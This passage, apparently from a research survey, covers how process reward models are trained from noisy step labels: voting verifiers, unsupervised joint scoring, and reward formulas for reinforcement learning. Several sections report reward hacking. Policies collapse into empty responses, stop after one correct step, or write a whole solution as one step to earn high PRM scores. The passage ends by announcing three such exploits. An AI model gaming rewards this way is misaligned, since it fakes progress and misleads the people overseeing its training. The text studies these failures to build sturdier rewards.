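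A filter that requires labellers to agree on the exact position of an error discards near misses, in which a completer places the error slightly too late. Ding and colleagues found many near misses on problems that the completer usually solves. Their method keeps them, and it worked best when it softened the labels for the two steps before the apparent error, rather than for none or all of the steps.

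Xie and colleagues replace doubtful labels, so they discard no steps. They train a PRM on labels that have already been through their check for self-correction, then use it to score every step in the training data. Where the score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score becomes the new label. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 44.3 to 57.4.

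The justification is that when most labels are right, a strong disagreement is more likely to mean a bad label than a bad PRM. Yet in the paper's own label test, with the same completer and checker, only 69% of the labels matched the human ones. The gain is still large, perhaps because the errors were too irregular for the PRM to learn. If so, the method would do worse with labellers that consistently make the same mistake.

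### Using neighbouring steps as well as votes

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) also consider whether the labellers agree about similar steps elsewhere. They work in biology, where experts can seldom label reasoning steps at scale. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 solutions containing 4.2 million steps.

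The procedure runs as follows:

1. Six labellers mark each step. Three are the same judge, Qwen3-32B, with different background material in its prompt. The other three are completers of different sizes, which write eight continuations each and call a step right if enough of them, with a threshold of one half, reach the reference answer. The judge sees the reference answer too.
2. The majority vote becomes the step's label.
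3. A self-consensus score measures agreement on the step. It equals 1 minus the variance of the six labels, each coded as 0 or 1.
4. A neighbourhood score averages the self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. Similarity comes from a model that turns text into vectors, and one version also requires the genes involved to be similar.
5. A threshold on each score sorts the steps into four groups.

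For labels of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "right" votes. It never exceeds 0.25, so self-consensus never falls below 0.75, even for a tie. Self-consensus is therefore usable with a threshold but almost useless as a weight, as the last column of the five-labeller table shows.

The neighbourhood score measures whether labellers agreed about a step's neighbours, but ignores which label they agreed on. A step marked "right" can therefore score highly even if labellers unanimously marked all 20 neighbours "wrong". The paper's mathematical analysis assumes that neighbours of reliable steps share their true label. This is a strong assumption when neighbours are chosen by text similarity, because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "gene A activates gene B" and "gene A represses gene B", can have very similar text.

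Chan and colleagues use the four groups to choose both solutions and labels. To choose solutions, they build a training set one solution at a time, always adding the one richest in whichever group is furthest below a quarter of the total, which deliberately brings in disputed steps. To choose labels, they mask some groups, so the PRM still receives those steps as input but isn't trained on their labels.

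In the main test, Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions per question about a type of cell absent from the PRM's training data, and the PRM picked one. With 100,000 selected solutions, the F1 of the chosen answers was about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000. The masking experiments gave these scores:

| Labellers on the step | Labellers on its neighbours | F1 from this group alone | F1 with the first group added |
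|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 63.4 | – |
| Agree | Disagree | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| Disagree | Agree | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| Disagree | Disagree | 52.4 | 64.2 |

The scores in the third column fall as agreement weakens, so agreement does tell us something about label quality. The first group holds about 62% of the labels and nearly matches the full set on its own. But adding any other group to it raises the score by about a point, and the group with no agreement helps as much as the second one. These results are weak support for discarding disputed steps. Chan and colleagues suggest that the last group mixes noise with a minority of steps that are merely hard.

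Other tests are less favourable. When a different model, rbio1, wrote the solutions, the PRM trained on everything averaged 73.7 across four cell types, and the two trained on 100,000 selected solutions averaged 72.3 and 72.4. On a separate task linking genetic variants to disease, selection raised accuracy from 83.4% to between 84.1% and 84.5%, but the test set has only about 146 questions, so the gain is one or two answers. In one version of that test, labels with no agreement of either kind gave higher accuracy than fully agreed ones, 85.2% compared with 79.0%.

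Nobody checked the step labels by hand, so all of this evidence comes from final answers, which can mislead. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Monte Carlo labels gave the best PRM for choosing among eight solutions and human labels gave the worst, but the ranking was reversed when the PRMs were tested on finding errors. The questions in the main test also have only two possible answers, so a completer that guessed would succeed half the time, which is the threshold for calling a step correct.

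### Learning how far to trust a step reward

A Monte Carlo label is a kind of vote among completions from the same step. If a completer succeeds 75% of the time from some step, 16 completions will typically produce between 10 and 14 successes, so one run might give a soft label of 0.63 and the next 0.88. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM called BetaPRM to predict both the chance of success and how certain that prediction is.

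For the solution up to each step, BetaPRM outputs two numbers: a mean μ, which serves as the usual step reward, and a concentration κ. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates between 0 and 1. A high κ makes the curve narrow. Training maximises the probability of the observed count, K successes in N completions:

$$P(K) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B\big(K+\mu\kappa,\; N-K+(1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\; (1-\mu)\kappa\big)}$$

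Here B is the Beta function. If the model predicts μ = 0.5 and 14 of 16 completions succeed, the formula gives that count a probability of about 0.2% when κ is very high, and 5.9% when κ = 2, which makes the curve flat. A confident mistake is therefore penalized more than an uncertain one. A further penalty grows with κ and with the gap between μ and K/N.

The uncertainty of a step is the standard deviation of the curve:

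$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

Two steps with the same mean of 0.75 can differ in σ, which is 0.19 if κ is 4 and 0.06 if κ is 50. To choose among 16 solutions, Li and colleagues average each solution's step means and subtract a penalty proportional to its share of steps with a high σ. Across four base models, this raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a PRM trained on K/N directly.

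They also use σ to decide when to stop generating. The model writes solutions in batches, and each solution gets a range of plausible scores. Generation stops if the leading solution's lowest plausible score is above the highest plausible score of every other solution. Otherwise, the method takes the most promising of the other solutions, cuts it at the first step that looks bad (or at the most uncertain step if none does), and samples new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy on all four benchmarks. Replacing σ with a measure based on μ alone lowered accuracy every time, so κ carries information that the reward lacks.

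However, BetaPRM is no better than the standard PRM at finding wrong steps. Its F1 on VisualProcessBench ranged from 0.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The standard PRM is also a fairly weak baseline here, because it learned from soft labels. For two of the base models, BetaPRM scored 61.0 and 62.9, about four and three points lower than Li and colleagues got with hard labels on the same dataset in their study of data selection.

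κ describes uncertainty about how often the completer will succeed, so if a strong completer recovers from a false step 16 times out of 16, BetaPRM learns to give that step a high reward with great confidence. The method handles noise from small samples, but only a different kind of labeller can expose a mistake that the completer makes every time.

### Which steps remain after discarding

Labellers disagree more about hard steps, so filtering by agreement reduces the share of hard steps in the PRM's training data. Suppose the five independent labellers are now 95% accurate on easy steps and 65% accurate on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Keeping only unanimous labels retains 77% of the easy steps and 12% of the hard ones, so hard steps fall from half of the data to 14%. If 4–1 votes are kept too, hard steps make up 33%.

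Real labels show the same tendency. Ding and colleagues found that correct Monte Carlo labels come mainly from problems the completer usually solves, so selecting for clean labels tends to select easy problems. In the visual dataset that Li and colleagues studied, a PRM trained on the quarter of solutions with the lowest average success rates scored 1.4 F1 points higher than one trained on the quarter with the most reliable positive labels. Many of the low-success quarter's positive labels were doubtful, but 12.6% of its steps were wrong, compared with 3.6% in a random quarter.

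Their theoretical analysis offers a rough exchange rate between difficulty and noise. Let q now be the probability that an ideal PRM would assign to a step being right, and η the chance that its label is wrong. The useful part of the training signal is then proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)$$

An obvious step with q = 0.95 and a perfect label contributes 0.048. A hard step with q = 0.5 contributes 0.15 if its label is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.05 if it is wrong 20% of the time. By this formula, a hard step is worth keeping until about a fifth of such labels are wrong, which is the error rate of the 3–2 votes in the first example. The formula assumes that right and wrong steps are equally likely to get a false label, which isn't true of Monte Carlo labels, so the threshold is only a guide.

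Items that labellers disagree on can be the most valuable for training if a trustworthy label is available. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on 61 examples, chosen because the model's own sampled predictions disagreed, gave results comparable to supervised training on the full dataset. The dataset supplied the answers, so disagreement only showed where the model had something to learn. When the labels come from a vote among the predictions, disagreement also makes the labels less reliable.

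Filtering needn't ruin a PRM's performance on hard problems, though. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues, trained on consensus-filtered data, accepted 85.5% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench and found the first error in 55.7% of the flawed ones. The corresponding figures for their PRM trained on 860,000 unfiltered Monte Carlo samples were 41.3% and 12.7%. Filtering left 1.5 million samples, so even a small share of hard problems is a large number of examples, and the unfiltered labels for those problems may have been too poor to be much use anyway.

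## Labelling steps by repeated checking and critique, with no reference answer

A completer can't label a step without a reference answer to check the step's continuations against. A model can instead read the solution and judge each step, but a single reading is often wrong. ScalePRM has a verifier read the same solution many times and takes a vote. Unsupervised process reward models (uPRMs) learn from a model that judges many different solutions together, and they favour the set of judgments that this model rates most plausible as a whole.

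### Sixteen checks and four rules

Rahman and colleagues first posted ScalePRM in December 2025, under the name SPARK. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, or 64,000 in all. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, marks each step of a solution correct or incorrect, with a reason for each judgment, and ends with a verdict of Yes or No on the final answer. The voting rules use 16 independent checks of each solution.

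There are four ways to turn checks into one training example:

1. The verdict vote finds the more common verdict, then picks at random one of the checks that gave it.
2. The step vote finds the more common label for each step separately, then picks at random a check that has the winning label on every step.
3. Meta-critique starts from a single check. The verifier criticises this check, then merges the check and the criticism into a revised one.
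4. The hybrid rule applies meta-critique to the check that the verdict vote picked.

Let $v_i^{(j)}$ be the label that check j gives to step i of solution s to problem q, and let $y^{(j)}$ be that check's verdict. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first three rules are then:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathbb{1}[y^{(j)} = y]$$

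$$v_i^* = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathbb{1}[v_i^{(j)} = v]$$

$$v_{\text{final}} = \text{Merge}\big(v_{\text{init}},\; \text{Critique}(q, s, v_{\text{init}})\big)$$

The two votes can give opposite results. Take the faulty pens solution, where step 2 says that 4 × 3 = 14 and step 3 subtracts 14 from 20 to get 6. Suppose the 16 checks come out like this:

| Number of checks | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Verdict |
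|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | correct | correct | correct | Yes |
| 5 | correct | incorrect | correct | No |
| 5 | correct | correct | incorrect | No |
| Majority | correct, 16–0 | correct, 11–5 | correct, 11–5 | No, 10–6 |

The verdict vote selects one of the ten checks that found an error, with an even chance that the check correctly places it in step 2. The step vote selects one of the six checks that accept every step. This happens because most checks found an error but placed it in different steps, so no single step was rejected by a majority.

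The step vote gives the worse label here. It would give the better label if the solution were sound and the ten objections were false alarms. It also does better when most of the checks that object find the true error and a few misplace it. For example, if the true error is in step 2, and nine checks fault only that step, three fault only step 3 and four accept everything, the verdict vote has a one-in-four chance of picking a check that misplaces the error, while the step vote always picks one of the nine that place it correctly.

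The step vote needs at least one check that agrees with the majority on every step, which gets harder as solutions get longer. If a check matches the majority on each step with probability p, independently, the chance that at least one of 16 checks matches on all n steps is

$$1 - (1 - p^n)^{16}$$

With p = 0.9, this is 99.9% for 10 steps, 87% for 20 and 50% for 30. In practice, about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions remained after filtering under each rule, so the requirement can't have removed many. Checks by the same verifier tend to repeat the same mistakes, which makes a complete match more likely but the vote less informative.

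A complete match is necessary only if the training example has to include written reasons. A PRM that learns labels alone could use the majority labels directly. ScalePRM also keeps nearly every solution however close the vote was, so a 9–7 vote produces the same training label as a unanimous one.

### Results on ProcessBench

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set of labels. The plain PRM outputs only the step labels and the verdict. PRM-CoT writes a reason before each label, and it was more useful as a reward for reinforcement learning. The table gives their average F1 on ProcessBench.

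| Source of the training labels | PRM | PRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Verdict vote | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Verdict vote, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Checks that see the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

The step vote is best for both models. GPT-4o, prompted as a critic, scores 61.9.

Meta-critique gives the plain PRM about half the gain of the step vote, with three verifier calls instead of 16. Applied after a verdict vote, it raises the plain PRM's score by 0.3 points and lowers PRM-CoT's by 1.3. The critique prompt includes a warning that a check may have missed an error, flagged a sound step or justified a correct label badly, and a suggestion to try another method. This can lead the verifier to correct a bad check, but also to abandon a good one.

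An earlier version of the procedure used human labels to guard against this. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge steps from PRM800K, criticise its judgments and merge the two. They kept a solution only if the second judgment matched the human label on every step. In the solutions they kept, the critique had corrected the first judgment on 14% of the wrong steps and 3% of the right ones. These figures don't measure how often a critique makes a correct judgment wrong, because the filter removed all such cases. ScalePRM has no human labels to filter with, so the judgments its critiques make wrong stay in the training data.

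Rahman and colleagues tested the labels directly by labelling 788 steps themselves. The step vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for labels made without a vote. That difference of about 100 steps is unlikely to be due to chance, but the people who designed the method also made the labels it was judged against.

If sixteen checks were independent and each was right on 76% of steps, their majority vote would be right on about 98%. The actual step vote is much less accurate. When it gives a wrong label, at least half of the checks made the same mistake, so the errors left after voting are the ones the verifier makes consistently.

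Voting makes these errors more common when the verifier overlooks them on most of its attempts. A majority of 16 checks overlooks a type of error only 3% of the time if the verifier overlooks it on 30% of its attempts, but 93% of the time if the verifier overlooks it on 70%. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses "strictness" for a verifier's overall tendency to accept or reject steps. A lenient verifier is probably lenient on all 16 attempts.

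### Does seeing the answer mislead the verifier?

Surprisingly, labels made without the reference answer train a better PRM than labels made with it. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, where a verifier that has seen the answer relies on it instead of checking each step independently.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence of anchoring. They collected 237 solutions by frontier models to 79 difficult physics questions and identified the first false step in each, partly with the help of physicists. Eight models then looked for errors with and without the reference answer. Seeing the reference raised the share of solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, and lowered it by 8 points when the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. Only 24 solutions had a right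 answer with flawed reasoning, so the true effect for that group could be zero.

They also gave seven of the models false references. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly without any reference. When the prompt presented the solution's own wrong answer as known to be correct, the models declared the solution free of errors in 98 of these cases. With the true reference, they did so in only two. A model could also be given a bad reference by accident, since Yeadon and colleagues judged the supplied reference answer to be defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

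But a correct reference answer helped the models overall. With one, they identified the exact first error in 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26%. ScalePRM's own results also show a benefit: labels from checks made with the answer gave an F1 of 66.4, compared with 63.9 for a single check without it. The reference-guided labels seem to come from one check per solution, so the main comparison is between 16 checks without the answer and one with it. A fairer test would use a vote among 16 checks made with the answer, but the table doesn't include one.

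The verifier can also use a reference in ways that make anchoring less likely. *SPARE* aligns each step with a full reference solution instead of only the final answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides the answer from the verifier, which labels every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on this prediction, so the step labels improve if careful checking leads to better predictions. Both methods still need references for the training problems.

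### How much depends on a stronger verifier

When the 14-billion-parameter generator served as its own verifier, single checks gave an F1 of 61.8, and the step vote raised it to 65.1. That gain of 3.3 points is close to the 3.6 points the vote added with the stronger verifier. Switching to the stronger verifier added only a little over two points.

The largest gain comes from the training itself. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scores 52.2 on ProcessBench when prompted as a critic, and training it on its own single checks adds 9.6 points, possibly because the verifier's random mistakes are too irregular for a PRM to learn. The prompt may also matter, because ScalePRM gives its verifier two worked examples of careful checking.

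This is somewhat encouraging for cases where no stronger model exists. But Qwen2.5-14B was checking solutions to problems of mixed difficulty, many of which it could presumably solve. On problems well beyond its ability, its mistakes would probably be less random, so neither voting nor training would average them out.

### Scoring many solutions together

Gadetsky and colleagues (May 2026) don't ask for written checks. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off how probable a language model finds that sign. To score the claim that the first error is at step j, they put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j:

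$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Here $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for the two signs after step t, rescaled to add up to 1. For the claim that there is no error, the first term disappears and the sum covers all the steps.

In the pens solution, suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 95% after step 1, 40% after step 2 and, if step 2 received a plus, 30% after step 3. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. The probability is 5% for step 1, 27% for step 3 and 11% for no error. S is the logarithm of each of these probabilities.

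So far this is an ordinary model judge that doesn't explain itself. The new part is that Gadetsky and colleagues put about 13 solutions into one prompt, one after another, and score all their proposed error positions together:

$$S(j_1, \dots, j_N) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \log p_{n,j_n}^- + \sum_{t<j_n} \log p_{n,t}^+ \Big)$$

The probabilities for each solution now depend on the earlier solutions and their signs, which act as worked examples. If those signs follow a consistent standard, the model can infer it and predict the later signs with more confidence. A consistent set of labels therefore tends to score higher than a haphazard one, although the formula does not compare any label with the truth.

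Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, had already used joint scoring to answer ordinary questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points across 13 language tasks. They also found that training could lead the model to give the same answer to every question, because a run of identical answers makes the next one easy to predict.

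The same problem arose with solution steps, where the joint score could be very high if every solution was labelled as having its first error at step 1, or if every solution was labelled as having no error. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when these two labels together make up more than about three quarters of a batch, counting longer solutions slightly more. In a batch of 13 equally long solutions, nine can have these labels without penalty.

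The correction assumes a reasonable mix of correct and incorrect solutions. If nine out of ten were correct, the true labels would incur the penalty. The training solutions came from PRM800K, with the labels removed. The uPRM is trained without reference answers, but they had helped determine which solutions were in the dataset, and therefore the mix of correct and incorrect ones.

The uPRM itself starts as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same model that provides the scores, with a small set of added weights to train. Training works as follows:

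1. The uPRM reads each solution separately and gives a probability to every possible position of the first error.
2. The procedure samples one position per solution from these probabilities.
3. The original model scores the sampled positions jointly.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the uPRM to make high-scoring positions more likely, with a bonus for keeping its predictions spread out.

With a small bonus, the uPRM became almost completely certain of its predictions by step 400 and reached the highest joint scores, which Gadetsky and colleagues treat as a warning of overfitting. With a large bonus, its predictions stayed nearly uniform. The researchers chose a value in between by looking at the training curves, so this choice needed no labels either. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, and the finished uPRM judges one solution at a time.

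### What the unsupervised model can do

On ProcessBench, Gadetsky and colleagues compared the uPRM with the same base model scoring each solution separately. The uPRM had a higher F1 on all four parts of the benchmark, with the largest gains on the two hardest. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 34% of flawed solutions, compared with 19% for the base model, and accepted 48% of correct solutions, compared with 44%. It still judges solutions to olympiad problems poorly, rejecting about half of the correct ones.

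Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the improvement to joint scoring, but their baseline was untrained, and ScalePRM gained nearly ten points from training on single checks. Comparison with a PRM trained to maximise the separate scores would show how much the joint score adds.

The uPRM looks better when choosing among complete solutions. Given eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it averaged 60.1% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained from the same base model on PRM800K's human labels. But all ten reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly separates good PRMs from bad ones. With a much weaker generator, Llama-3.2-1B, and 256 solutions per problem, a search guided by the uPRM beat a majority vote by 6.9 points. The advantage shrank with larger generators.

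The uPRM worked better as a reward for reinforcement learning than the PRM trained on human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed its training on uPRM rewards alone and averaged about 54% on the three benchmarks, compared with about 53% when trained on reference answers. With the human-label PRM, the same model collapsed within 50 iterations into empty or nearly empty responses, which that PRM rated highly. Training on uPRM rewards also failed with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which eventually learned to write one correct opening step and stop.

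To find out why the uPRM resisted exploitation better, Gadetsky and colleagues used supervised learning to train another PRM on the uPRM's labels. The empty responses didn't return, but the model instead exploited the new PRM by writing its whole solution as a single step. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the labels. Human labels are more accurate about individual steps, but the PRM trained on them was exploited sooner.

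### Comparing the two methods

ScalePRM and the uPRM are both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and have reported results on ProcessBench, so they can be roughly compared. The uPRM averages are the means of its four scores.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, probabilities of plus and minus | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
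| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Base model, prompted as a critic | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| ScalePRM, step vote, 32B verifier | 72.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 67.5 |

The base model finds errors better when simply asked for a critique than the trained uPRM does. ScalePRM's lead isn't mainly due to its larger verifier, since the version without a larger verifier reached 65.1.

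ScalePRM started 15 points ahead of the uPRM, which accounts for most of the final gap. Joint scoring and training raised the uPRM from 37.2 to 48.4, a gain of 11 points, while ScalePRM with the smaller verifier rose from 52.2 to 65.1, a gain of 13. The starting gap is probably because a critic can work through a calculation before choosing a label, whereas the uPRM's scoring model has to produce the sign immediately. ScalePRM's plain PRM doesn't write out any working when it is tested, so its gain from written checks must have come through the training labels.

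Written checks take a lot of compute. Checking each of 64,000 solutions sixteen times requires about a million checks, each of which goes through a whole solution. The uPRM avoids this computation, which may matter more than its lower F1 if the goal is only to rank solutions or provide a training reward.

The two methods also rely on different kinds of agreement. ScalePRM compares repeated judgments of the same step, so it removes mistakes that vary between attempts. Joint scoring compares judgments of different solutions, so it could in principle correct a judge that applies its standard unevenly, even if the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular step. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives some preliminary support for this. In its experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters assessed solutions by GPT-5, some of them deceptive. The deceptive solutions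 fooled the small model when it judged each one alone, but a measure of how well a solution fitted with others on the same topic gave the honest ones higher scores.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) follows a principle similar to joint scoring. Its algorithm labels a dataset, retrains the model on part of it, relabels the rest, and repeats this to make the labels easier to predict from one another. The weakness of joint scoring is that labels can be consistent with one another but track something other than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain a feature that stands out to the model more than truth, and that people may be unable to detect it. If a model recognises tidy algebra more easily than correct algebra, labels that track tidiness could get the higher joint score.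 Repeated checking has a similar weakness when the verifier prefers tidy algebra on every attempt, but a person can at least inspect the verifier's written reasons.

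## Turning step labels into a training reward

Step labels influence a language model only through a PRM trained on them. Even a good PRM only scores individual steps, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for the whole rollout or an advantage for each part of it. The formula that converts the scores into rewards or advantages matters because a poorly chosen one lets the model earn high rewards without solving the problem.

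### Training the PRM

In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues start their PRM from an ORM instead of a general-purpose model. The ORM judges a solution at a marker placed after it, and the PRM uses the same marker after every step, so PRM training extends the ORM's task from whole solutions to individual steps. With the filtered samples, starting from the ORM added 0.7 points on MathVista.

About four in five step labels are "correct", so a PRM can do fairly well in training by rarely marking a step wrong. To counter this, Wang and colleagues repeat the solutions that contain a wrong step. The benefit is slight. Showing these solutions twice added 0.4 points, showing them five times did no better, and showing them ten times added only 0.1. Repetition also can't raise the share of wrong steps in the data above their share in the flawed solutions, because it repeats the correct steps in those solutions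 too.

### Combining step scores into one score

Choosing among several solutions requires reducing each one's PRM step scores to a single number. Wang and colleagues compared using the minimum, the last score and the product. In one of their examples, an ant follows arrows across a grid, and the question is which animal it reaches. The model's solution traces the path wrongly in its fourth step but still names the right animal. Athena-PRM scored the six steps 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.12, 0.87 and 0.75, so the minimum is 0.12, the last score is 0.75 and the product is about 0.07.

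| Rule | Score of the ant solution | MathVista accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.12 | 75.2% |
| Last step | 0.75 | 75.1% |
| Product | 0.07 | 74.5% |

The product does worst, perhaps because it penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while three such steps have a product of 0.86. The results for the minimum and the last score differ by only one problem. *SPARE* uses the last score, citing other papers that found it works better.

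The test favors the last score because it counts a solution as correct if the final answer is right. The ant solution passes on that basis, so a rule that rejects it for its false step can lose a point. For training, the minimum seems safer, because a reward of 0.75 would reinforce the bad reasoning.

With Monte Carlo labels, the last step's label mostly reflects whether the final answer is right, so the PRM's score for that step is close to an outcome score. Yet that score beat the ORM, which reached 72.8%. Training on the earlier steps as well seems to have made the PRM better at scoring whole solutions.

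Wang and colleagues also used the PRM to choose training data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote eight solutions per problem, and they removed the ones with wrong answers. They kept only problems with two to six correct solutions, then fine-tuned the model on the solution the PRM scored highest for each problem. In a trial with 30,000 problems, this raised MathVista accuracy from 68.1% to 69.8%, compared with 68.7% for fine-tuning on all the correct solutions. With 150,000 problems, accuracy reached 71.4%. A PRM is hard to exploit in this role because it only ranks solutions whose answers match the reference, a protection that is missing in reinforcement learning without reference answers.

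### Four ways to compute the reward

Rahman and colleagues used their reward models in that setting. The policy, the model being trained, was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It first learned to tag its steps and answer by imitating a 72-billion-parameter model's solutions to 113,000 problems. It then trained with GRPO on 17,000 problems, writing 16 rollouts for each.

Let n be the number of steps in a rollout, k the number that the PRM marks correct, and y the PRM's final verdict, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The factor f is 1 if the rollout follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The four formulas are:

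1. The verdict-only reward is f × y. Every part of the rollout gets the same advantage, which the paper writes as Â and calls "process-aware" because the PRM judges the steps before it reaches its verdict.
2. The step-augmented reward adds the share of correct steps:

$$r = f \cdot \left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right)$$

3. Selective advantage starts from the verdict-only advantage and sets it to zero wherever it conflicts with the step label. A correct step in a rejected rollout escapes the penalty, and an incorrect step in an accepted rollout gets no credit.
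4. The global step reward gives step j a reward of $c_j/n$, where $c_j$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. It standardises these rewards using their mean μ and standard deviation σ over all steps of all rollouts for the problem. Step i then receives the sum from itself to the end of the rollout, mixed with the verdict-only advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = 0.8\,\hat{A}_{\text{verdict}} + 0.2 \sum_{j=i}^{n} \frac{c_j/n - \mu}{\sigma}$$

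Suppose Maya now buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and 2 notebooks at 2 dollars each, and again pays with a 20-dollar note. A rollout has five steps: the pens cost 12 dollars, the notebooks cost 4 dollars, the total is 16 dollars, 20 − 16 = 6, and the change is 6 dollars. The PRM marks the first three steps correct and the last two incorrect, and its verdict is No.

To keep the arithmetic short, take a group of four rollouts with five steps each. Two are accepted with every step marked correct. The third is Maya's, and the fourth is a rejected rollout with only its first step marked correct. Maya's rollout then gets these advantages:

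| Formula | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (reward 0) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Step-augmented (reward 0.24) | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Selective advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Global step reward | −1.02 | −1.15 | −1.28 | −1.41 | −1.11 |

Only selective advantage avoids penalizing the three correct steps. The step-augmented reward makes the penalty milder for the whole rollout, while the fourth rollout, with one correct step, gets −1.18. The global step reward penalizes step 4 most, but it penalizes the correct third step more than the false fifth one, because two errors come after step 3 and none after step 5.

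### Results against training on reference answers

Rahman and colleagues compared both kinds of PRM, using the verdict-only reward, with ordinary training on reference answers. They tested on six mathematics benchmarks, with either a single answer or 16 sampled answers per problem. The second column below shows the mean of the six published scores with 16 sampled answers.

| Training reward | Single answer | Mean of 16 samples |
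|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Reference answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM that outputs only labels | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM-CoT, which writes reasons first | 47.4% | 45.2% |

PRM-CoT's lead over reference answers is about the same in both columns. This is reassuring because two of the benchmarks are AIME exams with only 30 problems each, where a single-answer score can easily shift by several points. In a further control that assigned rewards by coin flip, accuracy stayed at its starting level.

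As a training reward, the plain PRM did no better than reference answers, although it had a higher F1 than PRM-CoT on ProcessBench. So how well a PRM found the first error in other models' solutions didn't predict which PRM would make the better reward. Written reasons may help because they let PRM-CoT redo a calculation before it gives a label.

Rahman and colleagues compared the reward formulas by their average score on three benchmarks, MATH-500 and the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. With PRM-CoT, selective advantage reached 44.0%, the global step reward 41.19% and the verdict-only reward 41.13%. The step-augmented reward did worst of the four. Reference answers reached 38%. These averages are comparable only with one another, because the six-benchmark results give different averages for the same three benchmarks: 45.1% for the verdict-only reward and 42.4% for reference answers.

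Using step labels explicitly thus gained about three points at best and lost accuracy at worst. One AIME problem moves the three-benchmark average by 1.1 points if each problem gets one answer, so selective advantage's lead could come from three AIME problems. Changing the reward model made a larger difference. With the verdict-only reward, an ORM trained on the same data reached 33.5% on this average and the plain PRM 34.0%, about seven points below PRM-CoT. Most of the benefit seems to come from the written check, and little from telling the policy which step was wrong.

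PRM-CoT has 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the policy, and was trained on checks from a 32-billion-parameter verifier. A reference answer supplies one fact about each problem, while PRM-CoT can also reject a rollout that reaches the right number by bad reasoning. Its rewards therefore pass on some of the larger models' abilities to the policy, so we can't conclude that agreement among checks is a better training signal than the correct answer.

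The comparison therefore shows that the judgments of stronger models can replace reference answers for training a weaker one, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show that a model could improve as much by training on its own labels. Testing that would require a run in which the verifier, the reward model and the policy all have the same ability. The earlier result with the 14-billion-parameter model as its own verifier is only a partial substitute, because it measured error-finding and the policy here is smaller than that model.

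### Three exploits

Before these runs worked, the policy found three ways to earn rewards without getting better at mathematics.

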